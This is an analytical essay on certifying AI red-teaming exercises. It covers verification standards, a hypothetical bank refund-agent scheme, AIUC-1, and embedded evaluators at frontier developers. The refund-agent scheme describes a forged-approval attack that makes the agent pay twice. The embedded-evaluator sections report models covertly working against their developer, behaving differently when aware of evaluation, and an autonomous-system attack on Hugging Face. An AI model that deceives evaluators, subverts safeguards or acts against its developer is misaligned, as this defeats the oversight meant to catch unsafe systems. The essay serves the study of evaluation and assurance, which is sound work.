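Verifiers focus on material errors, which are those that could influence the reliability of the claim or the decisions of the people who use it. Small errors can be material in combination. A wrong time on a transcript is unlikely to matter. Counting one flaw twice may not matter either, but writing up five flaws in four versions each would badly mislead a director who thought that the agent had 20 separate weaknesses. Qualitative errors can also be material. If the report describes a failure as a nuisance when the ledger shows that it cost £4,000, the bank would put its repairs in the wrong order.

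The level of assurance is the degree of confidence that a statement is meant to give, and it determines how thoroughly the verifier checks the exercise. BBSQ gives "absolute", "reasonable" and "limited" as examples and leaves each scheme to define them. In financial reporting, an assurer who gives limited assurance typically writes that they found nothing to suggest a material error, while one who gives reasonable assurance states that the information is right in all material respects. For the refund agent, limited assurance might mean reading all the transcripts and rerunning a few findings. Reasonable assurance would require many more reruns and a search through the bank's records. Absolute assurance is hardly possible for a system that may answer the same prompt differently each time.

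### Designing the programme

A verifier using ISO/IEC 17029 also has to apply at least one "programme", the standard's word for a scheme. The programme sets out everything specific to the field, including the kinds of claim it covers, the requirements for those claims, the skills verifiers need and the problems that prevent them from issuing a statement. A programme can be a law, an international standard or an agreement with a single client, so the bank and a verifier could write their own. Outsiders would then have good reason to read the criteria closely, because the bank would have helped to choose the rules for judging its own claim.

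ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2024), the technical specification TS 17035, expands the list of programme elements in an annex to ISO/IEC 17029. It gives guidance on how to design, develop and maintain a programme, what its owner does, how others can recognise it and how to handle logos and marks. It also says that a verification statement is normally a one-off. The statement has no period of validity, and a later verification is a new assessment rather than a renewal. This is the main practical difference from certification, which covers an object for a defined period. A one-off statement suits AI agents quite well. If the bank changes its agent in December, the November statement remains true of the version that the red team attacked, though it may be of little use to a customer in March.

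Under TS 17035, a client can also ask for a more limited service called "agreed-upon procedures", in which the verifier carries out certain checks and reports the results without giving an opinion on the claim. This may be the most realistic way to start with AI red teaming, because a verifier can report that it reran eight findings and seven recurred without anyone having to settle how reliable a finding must be. The directors get less help, since they have to interpret that result themselves.

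### Where the criteria could come from

The procedure is ready, but most of its criteria for red teaming are not. The closest published international text is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (November 2025), Part 2 of the 42119 series on testing AI. It contains both requirements and guidance, and applies the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of general software-testing standards to AI systems. Testers first identify a system's risks and then choose tests to suit them. The 29119 processes cover both scripted and unscripted testing, so they allow improvised attacks. Their documentation templates work for any AI system, so a programme could require the red team's plan and test records to follow them. Part 2 also deals with coverage measures, which show how much of a known set of items the tests have exercised. These are helpful for the agent's list of tools but less so for the endless ways a customer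 might phrase a lie.

Part 7, the red-teaming specification, is still in preparation. Its editor is ETRI, the South Korean research institute that proposed it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness*. ISO/IEC describes its scope as including definitions, attack vectors and the stages of an exercise. It will align with the 29119 processes "as appropriate", so a programme that starts from Part 2 shouldn't have to begin again when Part 7 appears. But the scope mentions neither the testers' competence nor any way to judge their advice. If the text keeps to this scope, Part 7 will help most with validity, and the programme's owner will have to look elsewhere for the rest.

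A working group has drafted Part 8, the companion document on systems that generate text. ISO/IEC plans for it to build on Part 7 and explain how to analyse and interpret results. It would suit the refund agent's conversations better than its money transfers. Buyers could also misread the title of Part 3, which is now a draft specification. The title uses "verification and validation analysis" in the engineering sense of checking a system during development, and ISO/IEC expressly excludes such steps from ISO/IEC 17029.

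Another draft, ISO/IEC 42007, covers the design of conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. Public comment on the August 2026 version, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026), closed on 3 November, so the text may still change. The draft is about assessing AI systems, not reports about exercises, so it is more relevant to certifying the agent. A European draft, prEN 18285, has a similar audience. StandICT.eu's *AI Conformity assessment framework (prEN 18285)* describes it as matching conformity assessment activities to the phases of a system's life.

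ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), the proposal from which 42007 grew, listed 25 properties that a scheme might assess, from accuracy to verifiability. This working text, which the current draft has superseded, noted that a property would probably be dropped if nobody could describe it in a measurable and assessable way. Applied to red teaming, this test would rule out criteria such as "the team was creative" or "the search was thorough" until somebody found a way to measure them.

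Until Part 7 appears, a programme could borrow from guides written for practitioners. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from the generative AI project of the software-security organisation OWASP, describes eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It covers agents as well as models and stresses reproducible findings. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) has also published a guide. As with Part 7, the programme's owner would have to reword the guidance, for example by changing "document your findings" to "every finding has a complete transcript".

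### A worked scheme for the refund agent

The scheme below is only an illustration, and every threshold, date and result in it is hypothetical. The bank makes this claim:

> From 5 to 16 October 2026, four testers from an outside firm spent 40 person-days attacking version 4.2 of our refund agent. They found 20 separate failures, each recurring in at least four of five attempts. Their recommendations address all 20. After we capped refunds at one per purchase, the double-refund attack failed in all ten attempts on 9 November.

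The programme sets criteria for all three things the bank needs to know.

| Question | Criterion | Evidence | Verifier's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | At least two testers have attacked agents that can act on accounts | CVs and client references | Call past clients and ask each tester to explain one of their own attacks |
| Competence | The named testers did the work and spent at least a third of it on the refund tool | Login records and session logs | Compare the logs with the timesheets |
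| Validity | Every finding has a complete transcript and, if money moved, a ledger entry | Raw logs and the test ledger | Trace each finding back to the raw records |
| Validity | Every finding recurs in at least four of five attempts | A frozen copy of version 4.2 | Rerun a sample that the verifier chooses |
| Validity | Failures that a single repair would remove count as one finding | The team's notes on causes | Question the testers and the bank's engineers |
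| Value | Every recommendation states which findings it addresses, its cost and its effect on honest customers | The report and the engineers' estimates | Compare the estimates with records of ordinary refunds |
| Value | Any repair in the claim has passed a retest | Retest logs | Repeat the attack with different wording |

The second row is needed because verification alone checks only whether a claim is true. A team that spent two days on the chat window with little effort, and reported this accurately, would have made a true claim. To cover effort, a programme must set a minimum, as this one does for time spent on the refund tool. Even then, logs can show that testers were using the tool without showing that they tried anything clever.

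The verifier signs the contract in September, before the attacks begin, so that the bank knows to freeze a copy of version 4.2. Freezing a copy would be difficult if the agent ran on a hosted model that the supplier could change without notice. The verifier would then have to rely more on transcripts and ledger entries, and the programme might allow only limited assurance.

When planning, the verifier decides that the most likely material errors are duplicate findings and failures that happened once by chance. It reads all 20 write-ups and reruns eight of the findings five times each. Seven recur at least four times. The eighth, in which the agent reveals another customer's postcode, recurs only twice. Five attempts leave a good deal to chance, but the result is enough for the verifier to revise its plan and rerun the other 12, which all meet the threshold. The verifier also sees from the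 transcripts that findings 6 and 13 describe the same flaw.

The bank could dispute this, but it corrects its claim instead. It now declares 19 separate failures, of which 18 met the threshold and one is intermittent. The verifier tests the refund cap by rewording the forged approval note, because a repair that blocked only the original wording would give little protection. The payment software enforces the cap whatever the customer writes, so the attack fails again. The verifier also notices that one recommendation, to switch off refunds over £50, includes no estimate of the effect on honest customers. The team adds that three in ten ordinary refunds exceed £50, so the directors can now see what share the change would affect. If the whole verification took eight person-days, it would add a fifth to the red team's 40.

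### What the statement contains

A colleague who took no part in these checks reviews the file and decides to confirm the corrected claim. The statement might then contain the following.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Client and verifier | The bank, and the name and address of an independent (third-party) body |
| Type of assessment | Verification, using historical data only |
| Claim | The bank's corrected claim of 20 November 2026 |
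| Dates of the exercise | 5 to 16 October 2026, with a retest on 9 November |
| System version | Agent 4.2, with its model, instructions and tool permissions as recorded on 5 October |
| Access | The customer chat, two test accounts and the agent's written instructions, but not the model's internal workings |
| Exclusions | The outside payment processor, attacks by bank staff, and languages other than English |
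| Requirements | The programme's name and edition |
| Assurance | Reasonable, with errors material if they would change the order of repairs |
| Conclusion | Claim confirmed: 19 separate findings, 18 of which met the threshold and one of which recurred in two of five attempts |
| Limits | Other flaws may exist. The statement does not cover later versions or predict the effect of repairs that the bank has not yet made |
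| Date and number | 27 November 2026, with a unique reference |

ISO/IEC 17029 requires the statement to identify the client, verifier, claim, scope, programme, decision and date, and to say whether the data are historical or projected. It does not require separate entries for the system's version, the testers' access or the limits of the conclusion. A programme for AI red teaming ought to add them. The insurer may never see the underlying report, and if the statement omits the exclusions, it might assume that the team tested the payment processor.

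Under ISO/IEC 17029, the verifier can issue a statement that confirms the client's claim or one that doesn't, and either can include comments. A red-teaming programme could borrow more precise labels from the verification of companies' sustainability reports. ISO's *Sustainability information* (2025) covers unmodified, adverse and disclaimer opinions. In ordinary assurance practice, a verifier gives an unmodified opinion to accept the claim, an adverse one if the claim is materially wrong, and a disclaimer if there wasn't enough evidence to form a view. A disclaimer would be appropriate if the model's supplier withdrew version 4.2 halfway through the reruns.

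If the bank wants to advertise a good result, ISO/IEC 17029 allows it to refer to the verification only in connection with the claim itself, and it must not give the impression that anybody certified a product. A badge reading "independently verified" beside the chat window would probably break that rule, because customers would think it describes the agent.

### The precedent in European finance

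Financial authorities in the EU already attest to individual red-team exercises, although these exercises target banks' networks and systems in general rather than AI specifically. In 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a common framework for threat-led penetration tests of financial institutions. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required the institutions that authorities select to undergo such a test, normally at least every three years.

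The institution proposes which of its critical functions the test should cover, and the authority validates the scope. Threat intelligence specialists work out who might attack the institution and how. A red team then imitates those attackers on live systems for at least 12 weeks, while the institution's defenders do not know about the test. Test managers from the authority follow the exercise from preparation to closure. Afterwards, the institution and any external testers give the authority a summary of the findings, a plan for repairs and documents showing that they followed the rules. The authority then issues an attestation that the test met the requirements. Authorities elsewhere in the EU can use the attestation to recognise the test, so the institution does not have to repeat it in each country.

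The attestation is narrower than the bank's verification statement. It confirms that the institution and its testers ran the exercise properly, not that each finding is correct or that the institution is secure. DORA also requires testers to have proven expertise and insurance against professional errors, and either to be certified by an accreditation body or to follow a formal code of conduct. An AI scheme could likewise check both the testers and the exercise.

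An AI scheme could also copy the timing of the authority's scope validation. It happens before the attacks start, so the institution cannot quietly drop the systems that did badly. A verifier who first saw the refund agent in November would not have this safeguard. Requiring a repair plan before the attestation would also be useful for AI, because some developers skip repairs in their hurry to deploy.

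The authority's independence would be harder to reproduce, because a bank does not choose its supervisor, but under a voluntary AI scheme it would choose and pay its verifier and could switch to another next time. An AI scheme also needs rules on recurrence, since an AI agent may fail on one attempt and behave properly on the next. The finance scheme can mostly do without such rules because there is usually clear evidence when a red team has broken into a network. A three-year cycle would also be far too slow for the refund agent, whose instructions the bank might rewrite every week.

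## Certifying the AI system, or placing assessors inside the developer

The statement on the refund agent confirms that four testers found 19 separate failures and that a cap on refunds stopped one of them. Customers who read it still wouldn't know whether to trust the agent with their accounts, because a verifier can confirm that a report is accurate even when the system it describes is dangerous. Some people would therefore assess the AI system itself instead of certifying the exercise, with red teaming as one source of evidence.

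They start with what outsiders want to know. A driver looks up a car's safety rating, not a certificate that the laboratory ran its crash test well. Similarly, the bank's customers, insurer and payment processor care whether the agent will lose their money. Red teaming can't prove that the agent is safe, but a well-run exercise can show that it isn't safe enough. A certifier, unlike a verifier, can then withhold the certificate until the bank makes repairs.

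A system certificate also requires someone to decide how safe the system must be. A red team can avoid that decision by listing flaws and leaving the directors to weigh them. But people already tend to take a promise to red-team as an assurance of safety, and a certificate for the exercise alone could add to that confusion.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 in 2025. It has more than 50 controls, covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Some require companies to install safeguards. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists an alerting system that flags high-risk outputs for human review. Other controls require companies to appoint third parties to test the agent at least every three months. The testers look for harmful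 outputs, such as offensive content, deception or high-risk advice, as well as answers outside the agent's intended scope and any other high-risk outputs named in a risk taxonomy (a list of things that could go wrong).

For the bank, an out-of-scope answer might be tax advice from the refund agent. The forged approval note would probably come under security. In that area, the Cloud Security Alliance says, the standard involves adversarial testing and safeguards against prompt injection (text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions). A less obvious failure, such as a refund in the wrong currency, might go untested unless the taxonomy included it.

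BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a certification that combines adversarial testing with a structured audit. BSI, the British standards body, carries out the "operational controls audit", which covers a company's governance, policies, processes and controls. AIUC runs technical retests every quarter between the annual audits. The auditor who interviews the company's managers may therefore never have attacked its AI agent.

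AIUC-1 auditors need accreditation, in the looser sense used in the industry. The accounting firm Sensiba received provisional accreditation while a witness audit was under way, and will get full accreditation when that audit is complete. In a witness audit, an assessor watches the auditor do a real job. This is better evidence of auditing skill than CVs are, but the bank would also want similar evidence of red-teaming skill for whoever tries to make the agent pay twice.

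BSI also certifies organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and three national bodies have accredited it for that work. BSI cites this as a reason to choose it for AIUC-1. Buyers should distinguish the two certifications, because a management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs its AI work in general, and the bank could hold one without anybody having attacked the refund agent.

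AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, have a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2 examinations. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, related matters such as privacy. Many business customers already ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, so the pairing could lead buyers to consider AI testing when they otherwise wouldn't. The two kinds of evidence complement each other quite well, because an accountant might find that the bank reviews the agent's permissions every month, as its policy requires, while testers find that a customer with a forged note can still collect two refunds.

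In August 2026 KPMG (2026) announced that aIQ Capture, a platform it had built on AI agents, had earned AIUC-1 certification. The platform underwent more than 900 technical tests, including prompt injection attacks and conversations in high-risk domains.

Suppose an agent passed 900 tests drawn at random from its ordinary conversations. The certifier could be 95% confident that the agent fails in fewer than about one conversation in 300, because an agent that failed more often would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. At that rate, a bank whose agent holds 10,000 conversations a day could still have about 33 failures a day. The calculation also doesn't measure how well the agent resists thieves, who choose messages they expect to work. For assessing that resistance, who wrote the tests matters much more than how many there were.

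### How the certificate depends on the red team

Suppose that half of all refund agents have a flaw that a thief could exploit, and that a certifier passes every agent in which its red team finds no such flaw. A strong team finds the flaw 80% of the time when it exists, and a weak team 20% of the time. These rates are invented to illustrate how much the reliability of a certificate depends on the red team's skill.

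| For every 100 agents tested | Strong team | Weak team |
|---|---|---|
| Agents certified | 60 | 90 |
| Certified agents that have the flaw | 10 | 40 |
| Share of certified agents that have the flaw | 17% | 44% |

All 150 agents would carry the same certificate. A certified agent tested by the weak team would still have nearly the same 50% chance of a flaw as before testing, but its certificate would be easier to get and probably cheaper.

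Quarterly retesting helps if testers keep trying new attacks. If the weak team had an independent 20% chance of finding the flaw each quarter, 29% of the agents that passed four rounds would still have it. If the team repeated the same attacks, the figure would stay at 44%. Retesting can also catch flaws that the bank introduces later, though a bank that rewrites its agent's instructions every week would release about a dozen versions between tests.

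Supporters of system certification therefore still need a way to tell a good red team from a bad one. If the exercise isn't certified, the certifier makes that judgement where customers can't see it. Even a certifier that employs its own testers would need grounds for confidence in their quality. A proficiency test or an outside check on a sample of exercises would provide some.

The AIUC-1 standard undergoes review every quarter, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. This addresses a common worry, shared by DSIT, that certifying methods would make them hard to change. A revision in January 2026 clarified existing requirements and added controls for voice systems.

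AIUC's business model has a less predictable effect on the quality of testing. The company writes the standard, runs the retests and is in the insurance business. An insurer that pays for an agent's failures has a good reason to test the agent hard, but a company that earns money from each new certificate has a reason to be lenient. Records of real losses could eventually show which incentive is stronger. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, AIUC proposed classifying AI incidents by factors including the source of the failure, the configuration involved and the control that prevented or limited the loss. With enough such records, anyone could check whether certified agents lose less money than uncertified ones. This is an advantage of certifying systems, since no comparable record exists of the flaws that red teams miss.

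### From periodic audits to resident assessors

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, change their systems continually and use them internally long before release. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), AVERI, an institute that works on frontier AI auditing, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". They range from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive its auditors. The levels describe how rigorous an audit is, so a developer could do badly in an audit at the highest level.

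Developers have begun to try more continuous assessment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) announced that evaluators from the consultancy Accenture would work inside Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's. They can observe models during training, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and deploys them, and talk to staff. Their work includes red-teaming models and testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

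Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had added METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, as an independent evaluator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR instead sees the information and publishes its conclusions. The bank would have much the same arrangement with a verifier.

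METR gained more freedom to publish under the new terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's October review of part of the August report, disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the review, though it made no redactions. METR had agreed to that work before the new arrangement and had seen only the internal risk report. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the embedded team can publish without a veto, but Anthropic can still require redactions.

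METR published its first results from this deeper access on 5 November. They concern how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, which is not red teaming, but they show what an insider can learn. Anthropic wrote in the public version of its risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below a factor of two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. Someone with only the public report could hardly have known how close Anthropic's estimate was to a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models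 had crossed an early warning threshold.

However, readers had to take much of METR's work on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely state its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have drawn different conclusions from it.

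### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" there too in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes what each will do.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
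| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for 2027 |

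Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw reasoning. They can also read selected evaluations and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

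Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, further bar it from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

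Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

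Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. That seems fair, since the published terms describe several well-defined investigations, which is much less than a general right to inspect.

### What an insider can check

Even this limited access lets assessors examine risks that a certifier testing a finished product can't. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, before release, and that many also depend on procedures, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test, so in Apollo's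 view no test of the final version could have caught it.

Embedded assessors can also check the red teaming itself. One of the four claims that Apollo Research will assess is that strong evaluations and red teaming do not lead OpenAI's models to subvert their safeguards. A clean result could mean that the models are well behaved, that the attackers were weak, or that the models recognised the test and adjusted their behaviour. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier joint work with OpenAI in which models behaved differently when they were aware of being evaluated. An outside certifier would see the same result in all three cases. An embedded assessor with training records, raw reasoning and access to earlier versions of the model has at least some chance of telling them apart.

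Access doesn't make an assessor competent. EconoTimes reports that Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Embedded assessors also mostly work without a pass mark. METR can judge that a risk is low, but a customer can't compare that judgement with another evaluator's view of another company unless both used the same requirements. Transluce has taken a small step towards common rules by agreeing to document its working conditions against AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This would let readers compare evaluators' working conditions, but not the safety of the models they examined.

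The bank is unlikely to want six resident assessors for one refund agent. But if the agent runs on a frontier developer's model, the bank might benefit from assessors at that developer, who could notice a problem in training that no customer would find. They would not see the bank's refund tool, so the bank would still need its own red team. Their warning might also reach the bank late. Under terms like Transluce's, assessors who found a serious flaw in the developer's next model could tell the developer and its oversight committee but couldn't publish the result while the model was still internal.

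## The case against certifying red teaming now

Accreditors, verifiers, certifiers and embedded assessors all need to tell a good red-teaming exercise from a poor one. Sceptics doubt that anyone can yet do this well enough to justify a certificate. Most have criticised red teaming itself, or laws that would require it, and said little about conformity assessment. Their arguments are still relevant to certification, because a scheme has to base its criteria on current practice.

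### Six exercises and 104 papers

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares six exercises that had public reports or news coverage. The exercises tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a range of models at the hacker conference DEF CON. For each exercise, the paper examines what people meant by red teaming and by success, what they tested, which risks they looked for, who did the testing and with what resources, and what resulted.

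The six exercises varied widely. Some organisers ran a single round, while others used early results to decide what to test next. One exercise looked for risks to national security, but most had vaguer aims, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. Crowdsourced testers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two developers reported red-teaming their models for six or seven months before release. Only three exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none came with a full account of its costs. Every exercise found problems, yet no developer decided against releasing its model, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the fixes had worked.

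Feffer and colleagues also sorted 104 research papers by method and type of risk. People tested by hand in 20 papers and with help from AI models in 42. Another 14 used programs that kept changing a prompt until it succeeded, and 28 attacked a particular part of the system, such as its training. Most of the papers, 69, dealt only with harms that people may define differently, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt only with harms that are unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data.

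A refund agent that pays the same refund twice has plainly failed, but people could disagree about whether it was too pushy with a confused customer. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) raises the question of who gets to define problematic behaviour, and a certifier would need an answer before writing a criterion.

Feffer and colleagues concluded that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them. They feared that it could become "approval-stamping", in which a company cites its red teaming as an assurance without disclosing what was found or fixed. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) adds that companies can adjust an exercise to suit their own view of the threat, then cite it whenever the public worries about AI. Sceptics can argue that a certificate would lend an outsider's authority to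 such an exercise.

The six exercises are a small sample, mostly from companies that chose what to disclose, and all took place before 2024. Practice may have converged since then, but ISO/IEC is still preparing its red-teaming specification. In April 2026, Singapore presented a companion standard intended partly to make results more consistent and comparable, according to Indiplomacy (2026).

Feffer and colleagues don't think that red teaming is useless. In all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They offer a bank of questions to guide future exercises:

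| Stage | What the questions cover |
|---|---|
| Before | The version under test and its existing safeguards; the threat and the specific vulnerability; the acceptable level of risk; how to judge success; whether others could reproduce the exercise; the team's expertise and likely blind spots |
| During | Whether the team's time and computing power match a real attacker's; its instructions, access and tools |
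| After | Who receives the reports, and the reasons for withholding anything; the resources used; whether the exercise succeeded; who will fix the problems, and how anyone will check the fixes |

They call the questions a starting point for discussion, and few of them have a pass mark. An assessor could record that the bank's four testers all came from cybersecurity, but would have no clear grounds to fail them for it.

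### False comfort

CSET warned that people mistake red teaming for an assurance of safety. It describes a result as only a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions. It also points out that the exercise starts from the developer's predictions about which harms its model might cause. Those predictions determine who joins the team, what it tests and what the developer does afterwards. A certifier who checks only that the team carried out its plan will not notice if the plan overlooks a harm.

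A red-teaming test may find no harmful answers because it used too few prompts, as Kaur (2026) shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one in every 1,000 prompts of a certain kind. A test with 520 such prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, would find nothing 59% of the time. If the chatbot failed on one prompt in 100, the same test would miss the problem only 0.5% of the time. To keep the chance of a false clean result below 5%, a tester needs 299 prompts for a failure rate of one in 100, but nearly 30,000 for one in 10,000. These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but many benchmarks reuse templates, which makes a clean result even weaker evidence.

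Improvised attacks are harder to count. When a tester bases each message on the last reply, Kaur treats the whole campaign as one trial. The bank's team may have sent thousands of messages in ten days, but they would count as one trial, or at most four if the testers worked separately.

One trial can still be informative. Suppose the team found no way into another customer's account. If the team would break into 90% of dangerous agents and only 10% of acceptable ones, its failure cuts the odds that this agent is dangerous by a factor of nine. If it would also break into 85% of acceptable agents, because it counts trivial lapses as break-ins, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and laboratories almost never report real ones, so a certifier can't say how reassuring a clean report should be.

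Sceptics can use this calculation to argue against certificates, but Kaur argues against dismissing safety tests. These tests provide good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones, and evaluators should state which claims their results support. The calculation is therefore a stronger argument against certificates that cover rare, catastrophic harms than against other certificates.

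### Certifying the wrong activity

A scheme could also set high standards for an activity that is too narrow. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that red teaming began as a way of challenging a plan's assumptions before anyone carried it out. In AI, it has mostly become a search for flaws in existing models. Attacks on the model alone miss failures that come from the software around it, the people who use it or the organisation that runs it.

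The paper would extend red teaming to seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, a red team would have asked whether the bank needed an AI agent for refunds or whether an ordinary web form would do. During maintenance, it might find that staff ignore the agent's alerts because most are false alarms. The October exercise came too late to question the need for an agent, and it would probably miss the problem of ignored alerts.

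Schemes that cover the whole application, as CREST's does, partly meet this objection. A certificate also doesn't have to cover everything, just as an electrical safety certificate for a house doesn't cover the roof. The sceptics' better point is that if only the ten-day attack earns a certificate, the bank may spend its budget on that and skip the awkward discussion at the start.

The broader kind of red teaming isn't ready for certification either. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* concedes that it would be hard to coordinate across an organisation, that lessons from cybersecurity may not carry over to AI, and that supporting tools still need development.

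Certification might also make the exercise worse. Feffer and colleagues cite an older work on computer security by Wood and Duggan, who insisted that red teaming "is not an audit" and warned that treating it as one could lead people to share less about possible weaknesses. The bank's engineers might tell a friendly red team that the ledger sometimes lags by several minutes, which a thief could exploit, but keep quiet if an insurer were going to read the result. This effect is plausible, though nobody seems to have measured it in AI red teaming.

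### Criteria that age and reward routine attacks

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) supports audits of AI developers but names two ways the criteria could go wrong. People could work towards meeting the criteria and neglect what the criteria were meant to measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The criteria could also become outdated, because standards change over years and AI changes over months. DSIT had similar worries about certifying methods while good practice is unsettled.

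The programme imagined earlier for the refund agent illustrates the first problem. It required every finding to have a complete transcript and to recur in four of five attempts. A team could meet both requirements in an afternoon with a stock trick from the internet. A fraud that takes three weeks of friendly conversation and works once in ten attempts would fail the recurrence requirement, even though a patient thief could still profit from it. A team that wants its report confirmed therefore has a reason to prefer the stock trick.

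Testers already drift towards easy attacks, even without certification as an incentive. In one of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, some testers with limited time kept probing the same type of risk because it readily produced harmful outputs. Buyers also have to distinguish meaningful testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" services, which mostly use prompts to try to get around a model's restrictions. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* (2026) aims to help them do this.

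A high count of findings can also mislead. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) warns that a larger number of harmful outputs may mean only that a company has tested more widely. A scheme that rewarded low counts would penalise thorough teams.

### The objection to mandates

In September 2023, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, held a workshop to advise the UK government before its AI Safety Summit. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) reports the workshop's conclusion that mandatory risk management should focus on a company's whole approach to risk rather than on red teaming. Participants considered red teaming useful for known and medium-term risks but weak on unknown or chronic ones. For the bank, a chronic risk might be an agent that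 wrongly refuses refunds slightly more often to customers who write poor English, which ten days of attacks would probably not reveal.

At a Carnegie Mellon workshop in February 2024, Hoda Heidari, one of Feffer's co-authors, likewise said that red teaming should neither be the sole focus of risk management nor replace it, according to the university's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024). The think tank IAPS, in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, also recommended that guidelines focus on outcomes instead of specific technical methods.

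None of this rules out a voluntary certificate. Participants at the RAND Europe workshop wanted shared terms and good practice, and those at the Carnegie Mellon workshop called for a move towards standards. But a voluntary certificate can become compulsory in practice. If the payment processor refuses to connect to any agent without one, the bank has little choice but to get it.

### What supporters of certification reply

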